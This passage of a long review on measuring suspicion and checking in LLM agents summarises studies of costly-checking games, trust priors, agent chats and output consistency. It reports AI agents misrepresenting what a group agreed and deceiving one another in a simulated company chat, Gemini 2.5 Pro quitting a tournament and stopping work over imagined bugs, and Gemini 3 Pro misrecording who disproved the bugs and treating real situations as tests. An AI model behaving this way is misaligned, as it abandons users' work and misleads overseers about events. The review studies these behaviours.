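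The parameters in these correlations are traits of the learning model, not the LLM, and Zuo and colleagues estimated them from people's choices. The LLM only adds its fixed preferences during simulation, and the parameters became harder to identify when its share rose above 0.3. In the standard condition, the researchers also told the LLM to choose evenly among the decks. An LLM that follows this instruction favours no deck, so it is unsurprising that the combined system behaved almost exactly like the learning model alone (average correlation 0.97 with GPT-4o). A payment agent built this way would have a well-defined level of suspicion, but only in the sense that an agent with a trust value stored in ordinary code has one.

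In *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025), the number to be recovered does control the LLM's output. The researchers wrote two opposed prompts for each trait, such as one describing an honest and modest person and one describing the reverse. At each step, the program computes the probabilities of the next token under both prompts and combines them. In the simpler version,

P(token) = λ × P(token given prompt A) + (1 − λ) × P(token given prompt B)

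λ is the trait level. A second version exaggerates the difference between the prompts and allows values of λ outside the range from 0 to 1. Yeh and colleagues preferred it because the LLM's questionnaire scores changed more gradually. They then had the LLM divide $100 between itself and a coworker. λ correlated at 0.74 with the amount given away when it controlled honesty and humility, and at 0.49 when it controlled agreeableness. When it controlled emotionality, the correlation was −0.03. Studies of people have found the same order.

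To infer λ from behaviour, they trained a small neural network on the trait descriptions and the LLM's responses in three economic games. The data covered levels from −10 to 2 in steps of 0.5, with 1,294 examples for training and 214 for validation. The mean squared error was 2.96 for honesty and humility, 2.19 for agreeableness and 1.28 for emotionality, so typical errors were between about 1.1 and 1.7 on a scale 12 units long. This is fairly good recovery, since always guessing the middle of the range would give a mean squared error of 13 if all levels were equally common.

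Recovery was best for emotionality, even though it had no visible effect on how the LLM divided the money. The network may have inferred emotionality from the other two games. It may also have inferred it from the wording of the written rationale that the LLM was instructed to give when dividing the money. A payment agent's suspicion could be just as easy to detect in a remark such as "this looks like fraud", even if it had no effect on whether the agent checks.

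Yeh and colleagues also tried to match LLMs to one human player over 25 turns of the board game Pandemic. They measured how well the LLMs predicted the player's moves using perplexity, where a value of 5 means the same uncertainty as choosing at random among five moves. The best setting lowered perplexity from 5.31 to 4.93 in one comparison, but in another, the LLM predicted moves better without interpolation (3.67) than with any interpolated setting they list. So the method can recover a level that the researchers set, but there is little evidence so far that it can measure a player whose level they didn't set.

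### Predicting held-out choices

A flexible model can fit noise in the data, so researchers also test it on choices left out of the fitting. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) ran this test on a task where agents gather information before answering, which is similar to checking. For all 38 agents, the fitted model predicted the held-out choices better than a baseline that used only how often the agent made each choice. The study also changed one parameter at a time and found that each had a distinct effect on behaviour. Varying L and c is meant to make the effects of p, b and β distinguishable too.

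*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) used held-out answers to test whether LLMs act as if they held beliefs. Nine LLMs were given 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

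Each case came with 16 prompts. Three required a probability in some form, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Twelve of the 13 decision prompts included an explicit probability threshold, a bet or a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error. For example, if missing a werewolf is nine times as bad as accusing an innocent player, an agent that minimises its expected loss should accuse a player when the probability that the player is a werewolf is above 10%. These instructions serve the same purpose as varying L and c.

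The model assumes that a single number z, the LLM's degree of belief in that case, lies behind all 16 answers. For a decision,

log odds of acting = a + s × log odds of z

Each prompt has its own estimates of a and s, with s constrained to be positive so that a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. When the LLM states a probability, the statistical model treats that probability as a noisy report of z, which sets the scale of z.

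Since nobody observes z, the likelihood of the answers in a case has to average over its possible values:

Likelihood = ∫ P(z) × ∏ P(answerⱼ | z) dz

P(z) is the distribution of beliefs over cases. Smolin and Wilder chose the parameters that maximised this likelihood over the training cases. In new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest.

For the most capable LLMs, predictions from one z put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported AUCs for these LLMs, summarized over the 16 prompts, were above 0.90 (AUC is the same kind of ranking score for yes-or-no answers). Weaker LLMs scored much lower. With capable LLMs, predictions also remained accurate for subject areas and types of instruction that the researchers had left out of the training data. Adding a second latent number or allowing more complicated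 curves brought no detectable improvement.

Asking an LLM directly for its probability also worked well. For the best LLMs, that one stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. A tester who wants to know the payment agent's p could therefore reasonably start by asking for it, if the agent runs on a capable LLM. This is less safe with weaker LLMs, which also used different thresholds depending on how the same decision was framed.

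In Werewolf, z is the agent's suspicion of one player after reading the transcript of one game, so it is not a trait. To measure paranoia, a researcher would still have to compare the agent's z values with how often players with similar evidence against them were werewolves, and check whether the z values are consistently higher.

### What counts as one subject

A psychologist who tests 50 people has 50 subjects. It is less obvious how many subjects there are in 50 runs of one LLM.

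Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, when they fitted the same learning models to people and LLMs. Mentalization is inferring what others believe or intend. In one of their games, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Sixty-seven people and seven groups of LLM agents, with 49 to 100 runs per group, played 150 rounds as the employee against a program.

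The researchers compared four models of the employee. In reinforcement learning, the employee repeats choices that have been rewarded. In fictitious play, the employee predicts the employer's choice from past inspections, and in influence play, the employee also considers how its own choices change the employer's expectations. The fourth model assumes the employee chooses to work at a fixed rate and does not learn. Influence play fitted people and GPT-5 best. When a prompt told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before making their own, influence play fitted them best too.

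The parameters also corresponded to people's behaviour. Participants who gave more weight to their influence on the employer switched between working and shirking more often and earned more. Those with a higher learning rate responded more to the employer's last move. In the LLM groups, these relationships were weaker and only partly present, because the copies of each LLM had almost identical parameters. Sohail and colleagues therefore consider the relationships interpretable only for people.

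This isn't surprising, because all the copies in a group had the same weights and prompt, and except for GPT-5 they ran at a sampling temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness. Behaviour can't correlate with parameters that don't vary, just as nobody could study how height affects weight by measuring one person 50 times. The result doesn't show that the parameters have no effect on the LLMs' choices. To test whether they do, researchers would need to vary the prompt or the LLM, or change something in the game that should alter a parameter.

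It also shows why a hierarchical model needs care with LLMs. The researchers first used the same loose starting assumptions for the LLM groups as for the people, but the group-level estimates were unstable, so they tightened the assumption about the group average.

In a second game, rock-paper-scissors, each person played three opponents in a row, but each LLM run faced only one. The researchers therefore combined runs in threes to form each LLM "participant", turning 566 runs of GPT-5 into 188 participants. They found that the way they combined the runs made no significant difference to the estimates, but each set of parameters still describes three separate conversations.

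According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the right unit of analysis depends on the study's design. It is the LLM when a study compares LLMs, the prompt condition when it varies prompts, and the run when it tests repeatability. Treating every response as an independent participant is an error called pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that fresh responses to one prompt may be independent draws from one LLM's output distribution, but they aren't independent the way different people are. Counting them as people exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

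For the payment agent, 300 runs can give a precise estimate for one LLM with one system prompt, but they contain almost no information about how suspicious that LLM is with other prompts. A tester who wants to measure suspicion across prompts would do better to write 30 prompts, run each one 10 times, and treat each prompt as a subject. Showing that suspicion and checking are correlated across LLMs would require many LLMs, because 300 runs of one LLM would count as a single observation.

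Sometimes a single run should be treated as the subject. Smolin and Wilder had two LLMs reason about a case five separate times, then collected several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which reasoning came before them. With five estimates for each of five pieces of reasoning, the 25 estimates would therefore contain about as much information about the LLM's average belief as eight independent ones.

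Beliefs inferred from one line of reasoning also predicted other answers better when those answers followed the same reasoning, though they usually had some predictive value when the reasoning differed. An estimate of the payment agent's suspicion from past runs is therefore a reasonable starting point for today's run. However, the agent may have changed its view during today's run because of something it read or its own reasoning, and an overseer would need several decisions from that run to detect the change.

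### Good fit and the agent's actual computation

The model that best fits an agent's choices may still reproduce them poorly. In the inspection game, a reinforcement learning model fitted DeepSeek's choices best under the ordinary prompt. But when Sohail and colleagues simulated the game from the fitted model, the simulated employee worked 66% of the time, while DeepSeek had worked 1.4% of the time. The same happened with GPT-4.1, where the simulated employee worked 59% of the time and GPT-4.1 had worked 4.8%.

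The model could rank first in the comparison because fitting scores its prediction of each choice given the agent's real history. If an agent has shirked for 50 rounds, it is easy to predict that it will shirk again. In the simulation, the model's choices depended on its own earlier ones, and they slowly drifted towards working. Researchers who relied only on the comparison would have described two LLMs as reinforcement learners, although both almost always shirked.

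Different computations can also lead to the same choices. Two models fitted GPT-5's choices in rock-paper-scissors about equally well before any penalty for complexity. In one, the player uses Bayes' rule to work out how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking, and in the other, the player adjusts its confidence by a simpler rule. The simpler model won, but the penalty favors it because it has three parameters instead of five. The choices gave little evidence of which method GPT-5 was using.

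Sometimes two models are mathematically equivalent, so no amount of choice data can separate them. Ostwald and colleagues prove this for a simple learning task, in which Bayesian updating produces the same decisions as a rule that corrects each estimate by a shrinking fraction of the latest error. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how often a supplier's messages are honest and puts the chance at 1/2. After one honest message, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior raises the estimate to 2/3. An agent that moves its estimate a third of the way towards 1 gets the same result without representing a prior.

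Ma and colleagues faced a similar problem when they estimated how LLMs weigh prior expectations against observations. Their basic Bayesian model predicts a straight-line relationship between the true quantity and the LLM's answer, but a simple rule of thumb could produce the same line. They therefore relied on how the estimated weights shifted when they changed the conditions, rather than on how well the model fit under fixed conditions.

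A tester could check the payment agent in the same way. If the agent learns that the share of false messages has fallen from 15% to 5%, the estimate of p should fall, while b and β should stay about the same. If b falls instead, the parameter labelled as habit is changing with evidence about fraud, so the labels are probably wrong.

Passing this test would make the estimates more useful for predicting the agent, but the LLM might still reach its choices without computing anything like pL − c. Smolin and Wilder accept the same limit when they write that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that LLMs have beliefs.

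## What have measurements of suspicion and checking found?

Without instructions to be suspicious, LLM agents differ greatly in how much they check and how they react to a partner's mistakes. The most direct evidence comes from *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen's experiment with costly checking.

### Paying to check a partner

Four agents called A, B, C and D must assemble a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent has one arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself.

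In each round, an agent can pass, check or volunteer. An agent that checks spends one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solves it independently. An agent that volunteers submits a password that uses the endorsed answers. A correct password frees all surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random, so endless checking is also dangerous.

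A, B and C run on the LLM under test, while D gives answers that Chen scripted. The agents never see directly that D was wrong, but they can infer it if a check gives a different answer or a volunteer dies.

Some LLMs check more than others by default, so Chen compared each one with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game and the share of those checks aimed at D. In the last condition, D was wrong in the first of eleven games and right in the other ten. The averages for that condition cover only those ten.

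| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong once | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, D wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
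| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always right, the first four models checked 58% to 85% less than they did without memory. GPT-5.4-mini checked 41% less, a drop that Chen reports as statistically significant in the main results but not in the appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed.

This drop is evidence about updating, because the agents checked less once they had a good record to go on, but it reflects growing trust in the whole team, not just in D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 checked D only about 0.2 times per game, so D can account for less than a tenth of its drop of 2.4. The rest came from fewer checks of A, B and C, which were copies of GPT-5.1 and also had a good record. For Opus 4.6, D accounts for roughly 30% of the drop.

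The number of checks a model makes without memory can't be read as its threat prior. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have checked three times as often as GPT-5.4-mini because it assigned errors a higher probability, had a stronger habit of checking, or put more weight on avoiding a wrong password. Chen didn't vary the price of a check or the penalty for a wrong password, so the results can't separate these explanations. The share of checks aimed at D is also a poor measure of initial suspicion, because in the first round every model checked only the first or second puzzle on the list, and D always had the fourth.

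Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest to showing verification bias. It made nearly six checks per game even when D was always right and there was almost nothing to find. Its agents kept an average of 0.86 coins per game, compared with 3.80 for GPT-5.1. In the conditions where D sometimes failed, only 44% of Flash's agents survived, and 99% of the deaths happened because nobody volunteered.

Even so, Flash may not have been biased relative to its own beliefs. If it never became confident in its partners, its checks may have been reasonable, and the fault would lie in how it updated those beliefs. It may also have been reluctant to volunteer for some other reason, and filled the time with checks. GPT-5.1's success depends on the rules too. It checked the least, and wrong passwords caused 32% of its deaths, so its policy might do much worse in a game where a wrong password killed the whole team.

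### The effect of a failure

After D's single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro singled D out for more checks. GPT-5.1 checked D 0.6 times per game, up from about 0.2 without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked D 0.8 times, up from 0.1. Ten correct answers in a row did not reduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall checking of D's team, which stayed about the same as without memory.

The two Claude models still aimed about a quarter of their checks at D, the share expected from picking among the four puzzles at random. Chen interprets this as renewed checking of the whole team. That fits Opus 4.6, which made 2.1 checks per game instead of 1.3, but not Sonnet 4.6, which made 2.2 checks per game whether or not D had failed. After D failed twice in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%. The models may therefore differ mainly in how much evidence they need before they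 single out a particular partner.

Trust also broke down after it had formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9.

Checking fell again as D continued to answer correctly, but more slowly than it had with a partner that never failed. Even an unbiased agent should recover slowly after an error. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over D's error rate and applies Bayes' rule would put the chance of an error next time at 8% after ten correct answers, and at 17% after one error and nine correct answers. To show paranoia, which here would mean giving reassuring evidence too little weight, Chen would have to show that the agents' suspicion stayed above this kind of baseline.

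### Chen's reply to the Bayesian objection

Chen accepts that the agents may partly be applying Bayes' rule to D's record, but says that acting on a partner's record is what the study means by trust. Chen also argues that the agents' behaviour departs from simple updating. An agent that only counts failures should respond the same way to two failures however far apart they are. If anything, spreading them out should cause more suspicion at the end, because the second failure is more recent. Yet the agents aimed a smaller share of their checks at D when its failures were spread out. For Opus, the share was 53% when D failed in games 1 and 2, and 37% when it failed in games 1 and 5. For Sonnet, the shares were 57% and 24%.

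Chen attributes this to agents carrying their memory from game to game as a short written summary. After two failures in a row, an agent may write that D is unreliable, but it may see two scattered failures as slips.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because D had failed only once so far in three of the nine games behind the figures for spread failures. If Opus aimed 25% of its checks at D in those three games, as it did after a single failure, it aimed about 43% at D in the other six, which is closer to the 53% for adjacent failures. The same correction makes almost no difference for Sonnet. The total number of checks was nearly the same in both conditions, so the timing of the failures affected whom the agents checked more than how much they checked. Agents also have to infer D's errors from conflicting answers and deaths, so the same number of errors may not give them the same evidence.

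A more sophisticated Bayesian could also react more strongly to adjacent failures than to separated ones. Suppose an agent thinks that D is either sound, with a 5% error rate, or faulty, with an 80% error rate, and that D has a 10% chance of switching between the two after each game. The agent starts out 10% sure that D is faulty. Two adjacent failures raise this to 96%, but two failures with three correct answers between them raise it only to 71%, because the correct answers lead the agent to conclude that D had recovered.

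But three correct answers after the adjacent failures would lower this agent's suspicion from 96% to 7%, whereas Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at D in games 9 to 11. The results are therefore evidence that Opus doesn't only count failures, and its lasting suspicion of D is hard to explain with this simple model of recovery, but they don't rule out Bayesian updating in general.

The samples are small, with five runs per model when D was always right and ten for each pattern of failures. Chen therefore treats the differences between models as descriptive.

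### What LLMs expect from a stranger

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to isolate the belief an LLM starts with. They used the trust game, in which player A sends part of $10 to player B, the amount is tripled, and B decides how much to return. The share an LLM expects B to return is roughly the opposite of a threat prior, since a low share means it expects B to take advantage.

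Asking for this expectation once would give an answer that depends on whatever examples are in the prompt. Yan and colleagues instead built a chain of prompts:

1. The LLM sees five past transactions, in which A sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and predicts what share the next B will return.
2. A program uses that prediction to simulate five new transactions. If the prediction is 0.6, B returns each dollar received with a probability of 60%.
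3. The LLM sees only the new transactions, in a fresh prompt, and predicts again.

The simulated transactions are based on the previous prediction, so the LLM's own expectations gain influence with each step while the effect of the first examples fades. Suppose its prior is as strong as having seen B return 10 of 25 dollars, a share of 0.4, and the chain starts at 0.9. The five examples cover 75 dollars, of which B returns 67.5 on average. The LLM's estimate is then (10 + 67.5)/100, or 0.775, and in the next step it falls to about 0.68. Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.4, so after 30 steps the starting point has almost no effect.

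The chain's average is easier to interpret than its spread. If the LLM in this example always reported its best estimate, the chain would settle around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.06, smaller than its prior's 0.10. The chain would reproduce the whole prior only if the LLM drew its answers at random from its updated beliefs.

Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains of 30 steps for each of 20 LLMs, starting from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. They compared the results with a meta-analysis of games between people, where B returned 37% on average. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to this human pattern, while Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns. For Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the predictions formed two clusters, so a single number would describe these models badly.

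The human figure shows what people returned, so it can serve as a baseline for accuracy. An LLM that expects people to return less than 37% is too pessimistic, at least on average. This could affect whether it sends money, because sending is profitable only if B returns more than a third of what arrives. A player who expects 30% should send nothing, even though sending money to the average B would leave them slightly better off.

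However, the LLMs had nothing at stake, because the prompt told them to imagine they were behavioural economics researchers predicting what someone else would do. An LLM could make a pessimistic forecast in this role and still trust its own partners. Yan and colleagues also tested the prior on behaviour by having GPT-4.1 play B after seeing one past transaction. The prior from the chains predicted its decisions only slightly better than the human prior did (correlations of 0.823 and 0.817). This test also measured how much GPT-4.1 gives back, not how willing it is to rely on others.

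In a further experiment, the players had personas, and GPT-4.1's expectations varied with how warm and competent the persona seemed. So even with the chain method, an LLM may have different threat priors for different kinds of partner.

### Doubts about other agents' honesty

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) recorded suspicion as it arose in a simulated company chat where agents had good reason to mislead one another. Each agent represents an employee. Alice and Carol have both told friends privately that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them must join his project. Their agents are instructed to keep private matters private, while the agent running the meeting presses them for reasons.

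To measure suspicion, the researchers had another LLM read each agent's full record, including its reasoning, its messages and its notes to its employee. This judge listed every point at which the agent considered that another agent might be untruthful, and noted whether the agent concluded this, suspected it or dismissed it. The data covered 82 runs with eight open-weight models and the strictest confidentiality instructions.

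Excluding dismissed doubts, the judge found 187 doubts across 60 of the 82 runs, of which 93 were conclusions and 94 were suspicions. Among the models with ten runs each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 40 doubts and GLM-5.2 had 12. About half of the doubts concerned an agent misrepresenting what the group had said or agreed. Other common targets were false claims about an agent's own situation (46) and pretexts (27). Agents raised 62% of their doubts publicly in the chat, shared 18% only with their employee, and did not visibly express the rest.

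Having many doubts in this setting does not make an agent paranoid, because the judge recorded what agents believed without knowing whether they were right. In a largely overlapping set of runs, 28% of Alice's and Carol's agents made false claims, and another 41% misled others by giving a true but secondary reason as their real one. These two agents were also the targets of 134 of the 187 doubts. An accurate agent should have started out quite suspicious of them. Since 22 runs contained no doubts that counted, some agents may have been too trusting. Taraz and colleagues could measure the rates of false alarms and missed deceptions by matching each doubt to the truth of the statement it concerned.

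Some of the reasons for doubt also look sensible. For example, agents became suspicious when someone rejected a project because of a scheduling clash that would affect only the first meeting. In 62 runs, Alice's or Carol's agent considered whether the other woman was also avoiding Bob, as she was. In a separate run with weaker confidentiality instructions, suspecting this hidden motive made Alice's agent more cooperative. Instead of pressing Carol again to work with Bob, it privately offered to join her in taking the problem to the manager.

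These doubts reflect what agents believed after reading a conversation, so they don't reveal a threat prior. They also don't measure verification bias, because the experiment didn't penalize agents for checking a claim.

### Agreement with conspiracy theories

A questionnaire provides weaker evidence. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) gave four open-weight LLMs statements from surveys of conspiracy thinking, one at a time, and had them rate their agreement from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 3.4 for statements that nothing happens by coincidence, but only 2.2 for statements about UFOs.

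Corso and colleagues interpret the higher scores as moderate agreement with core conspiracy beliefs. But they prompted the models to "predict an answer" without specifying whose, so a model may have been predicting a typical person's answer. The models also moderately agreed with statements from a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, which suggests that they may tend to agree with statements regardless of content. Some agreement that the truth is hidden from the public is also reasonable, because governments do keep secrets.

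A version of Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed showed the highest agreement, while Qwen3 was the most sceptical. Scores may therefore depend on what a model has learned to avoid endorsing. As with the questionnaires Milano and Marocco gave their models, the scores don't show whether a model would check a colleague's invoice more often.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village

In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents pursue goals over weeks or months using computers and a shared chat. Pillay (2026), in the TIME article *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities*, called one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, "paranoid". During a chess tournament, the agent became convinced that bugs in its environment were preventing it from playing. When staff suggested working around them, it called this response "deeply disappointing", quit, and appointed itself the tournament's historian.

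Kozobarich and Horwitz, two long-term observers with no connection to the project, describe the same episode and others like it in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. They write that the agent once led the others in a week of debugging that produced reports of 26 bugs, and that the director of the Village then told the agents the problems were mainly user error.

If he was right, Gemini 2.5 Pro's suspicion went beyond the evidence. It concerned tools more than people, but it resembles a high threat prior, since the agent took a failed click as evidence of a hostile platform. The agent often blamed a button before running a simple test that could have shown whether it worked, so this was not excessive checking. In the checking model, an agent that is almost certain of a threat refuses to act instead of checking, and Gemini's quitting the tournament looks similar.

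A simpler explanation also fits the agent's behavior. The agent was bad at operating a computer, so it really did encounter one failure after another. It also kept notes that gave earlier failures names such as "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell", and reading them could make each new failure look like part of a pattern. Other agents reinforced this interpretation. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Claude agents, which were usually more trusting, came to accept the bug reports and sometimes stopped attempting tasks. An agent in such a group may be updating reasonably on evidence from a poor source.

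The visible reasoning is also questionable evidence. Both accounts mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro called two competitors "smug bastards" in its reasoning while congratulating them in the chat. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate, smaller model wrote the reasoning summaries that viewers saw. If so, the insult may not reflect anything that affected the agent's behaviour. They describe their article as far from rigorous. Neither account counts how often the agent was suspicious or compares that rate with other agents'.

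Gemini 2.5 Pro was still behaving in this way in November 2026. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile on the Village's website, reports that the agent blames its tools before checking them and retracts when someone shows it the logs. It once took harmless proposed code changes for sabotage and withdrew a theory about its hostile environment when its own tests disproved it, but the retraction didn't last. Some of its difficulties with text input and the browser were real. (Another LLM wrote this summary, which carries a warning that it may contain errors.)

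The newer Gemini 3 Pro showed similar suspicion in the Village but responded differently. When the director said that Gemini models tended to mistake their own errors for bugs, the agent asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. The agent accepted this result but recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself. These accounts do not establish whether later Gemini models in the Village share the tendency. In Chen's game, Gemini 3.1 Pro readily stopped checking reliable partners, but suspicion of partners is different from suspicion of tools.

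### Gemini 3 Pro and the date

In November 2025, users reported that Gemini 3 Pro often treated real situations as tests or simulations. In the best-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release, and it denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accused him of trickery. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

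Outdated knowledge explains much of this. News from 2025 looks invented to a model whose training data end in 2024, and people try to trick chatbots. Storyboard18 also reports that some users had similar trouble convincing other LLMs of recent facts, so the confusion was not unique to Gemini 3 Pro. Still, the accusation went beyond the evidence. Companies release models months after their training data end, so a model should expect that time has passed. Gemini 3 Pro had a poor prior about the date, but it updated normally when it got better evidence.

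In early 2026, a user described conversations in which suspicion was harder to justify. Gemini 3 Pro had the current date and search results about recent events, but its reasoning treated the results as satire or a simulated future. It usually still gave a sensible answer. Explaining away reassuring evidence in this way is the second form of paranoia. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem was.

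Kozobarich and Horwitz saw the same confusion in the Village, where Gemini 3 Pro believed it was in a "simulated 2025" and suspected it was being tested. The suspicion was partly correct, because the Village is an experiment.

In 2026, agents still doubted that real situations were real. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute incident report about agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and dealing with real people.

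## Do the estimates hold across prompts, tasks and repeated runs?

A tester who has estimated the payment agent's suspicion will want to apply the estimate to other messages and jobs. The estimate may fail to hold in several ways, each of which needs its own test. The agent may choose differently when it repeats the same task or when someone rewords the request. It may be wary of invoices but careless with passwords. It may also describe itself as cautious and then pay without checking.

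The studies below used models ranging from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to those released in the second half of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, so the results are better evidence of how estimates can fail than of how often they would fail with current agents.

### The same task run again

The checking model already allows for some variation between runs. If the suspicious agent checks with a probability of 73%, two runs from the same starting point will end in the same choice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), even though its parameters haven't changed. The rate of checking should stay about the same across sets of runs. If the first 100 runs contain 73 checks, another 100 should usually contain between 61 and 85.

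Real agents vary between runs too. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions that required combining facts from several articles. The agents could search for titles, retrieve an article or give an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Mehta also ran a smaller test on 20 questions, with five runs at each temperature. The table shows the average number of different action sequences per question.

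| Model | 10 runs, temperature 0.7 | 5 runs, temperature 0.7 | 5 runs, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

At temperature 0, Claude and Gemini repeated themselves exactly, but GPT-5 and Llama did not. The same temperature can also have different effects on different services. At 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs, because temperature had little effect until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. Any differences in choice consistency (β) measured between models at that point would have been partly due to the services' software rather than the models themselves.

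Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5, so Mehta's emphasis on early divergence mainly applies to Llama. Mehta suggests that the first search largely determines what follows. If so, a payment agent's first lookup could affect whether it makes a second.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, studied office tasks such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Six models ran 19 tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1. One of the measures compares the order of tool calls in two runs:

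Similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

If one run of the payment agent looks up the supplier, searches the mailbox and pays, and another skips the mailbox search, the runs differ by one edit. The longer run has three calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The average similarity of tool calls in Yagubyan's study was 0.87. The details that agents gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, matched less well, at 0.69. This second measure is strict, since it treats "Alice" and "alice" as different and gives no credit when two runs call different tools at the same step. Vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered the similarity of tool calls from 0.89 to 0.79 and the match in details from 0.72 to 0.52. The first difference between runs occurred in the first two steps 60% of the time,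 but even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so there was little room to diverge later.

Two runs can get a high similarity score even if the agent verified the bank details in only one of them. If each run has ten calls and the other nine match, the score would be 0.9. To measure verification bias, a tester should record whether the agent made the check, rather than how similar the whole runs are.

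Variation between runs also depends on the decision. Mehta's models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when their ten runs followed at most two different sequences, and 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. Much of this gap was due to the difficulty of the questions, and for Claude the link between variation and accuracy disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. The checking model similarly predicts that an agent's choices vary most when checking and not checking are about equally good, so a tester has to compare two agents' β on the same decisions.

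An agent can be consistently wrong, as Mehta's models were on 5.5% to 10% of questions. Consistent agents can also be hard to rank reliably. When Mehta drew one run per question at random, the accuracy ranking of the four models differed from the full ranking 29% of the time, even with 200 questions. A ranking by suspicion could be just as unreliable if the models have similar levels of it.

### The same question reworded

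Researchers can separate the effect of wording from chance by setting the temperature to 0 and changing only the prompt. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues did this in most of their tests for *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They collected over two million answers from 25 open-weight models to two personality questionnaires, one on broad traits such as agreeableness and the other on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

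They first put the questions in 250 different orders. The models answered one question at a time with their earlier answers still in the context, so each new order changed what they had read before a given question. Reordering the questions was enough to change the scores. Larger models' scores varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

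A standard deviation of 0.3 is small. A model that answers 4 in nine of ten orders and 3 in the other has this standard deviation. Averaging over several questions about the same trait reduces the variation, unless the answers shift together. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current LLMs may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but shifts of this size on a questionnaire can't establish that.

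Keeping the earlier conversation in the context made the largest models more consistent and the smaller ones less so. Reasoning before answering generally made the answers vary more between runs, although it also made them more probable within each run in most of the models where the researchers could measure this. Tosato and colleagues think that a model produces different justifications in different runs, which then lead to different answers. A payment agent that reasons first could therefore give its final choice a probability of 99% in every run and still choose differently between runs. A tester who estimated β from those final probabilities would overestimate it.

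Persona prompts also affected consistency. A Buddhist monk persona reduced the variation, and one based on diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia increased it (although the paper's chart labels that persona "depression"). A persona meant to make an agent more suspicious could therefore also lower its β.

An estimate that stays the same when the prompt is reworded may still be unsound. In CoBRA, plain descriptions of a bias barely changed the agents' behaviour, so stable results across such descriptions would show only that the descriptions had little effect.

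### Fitted preferences under a new description

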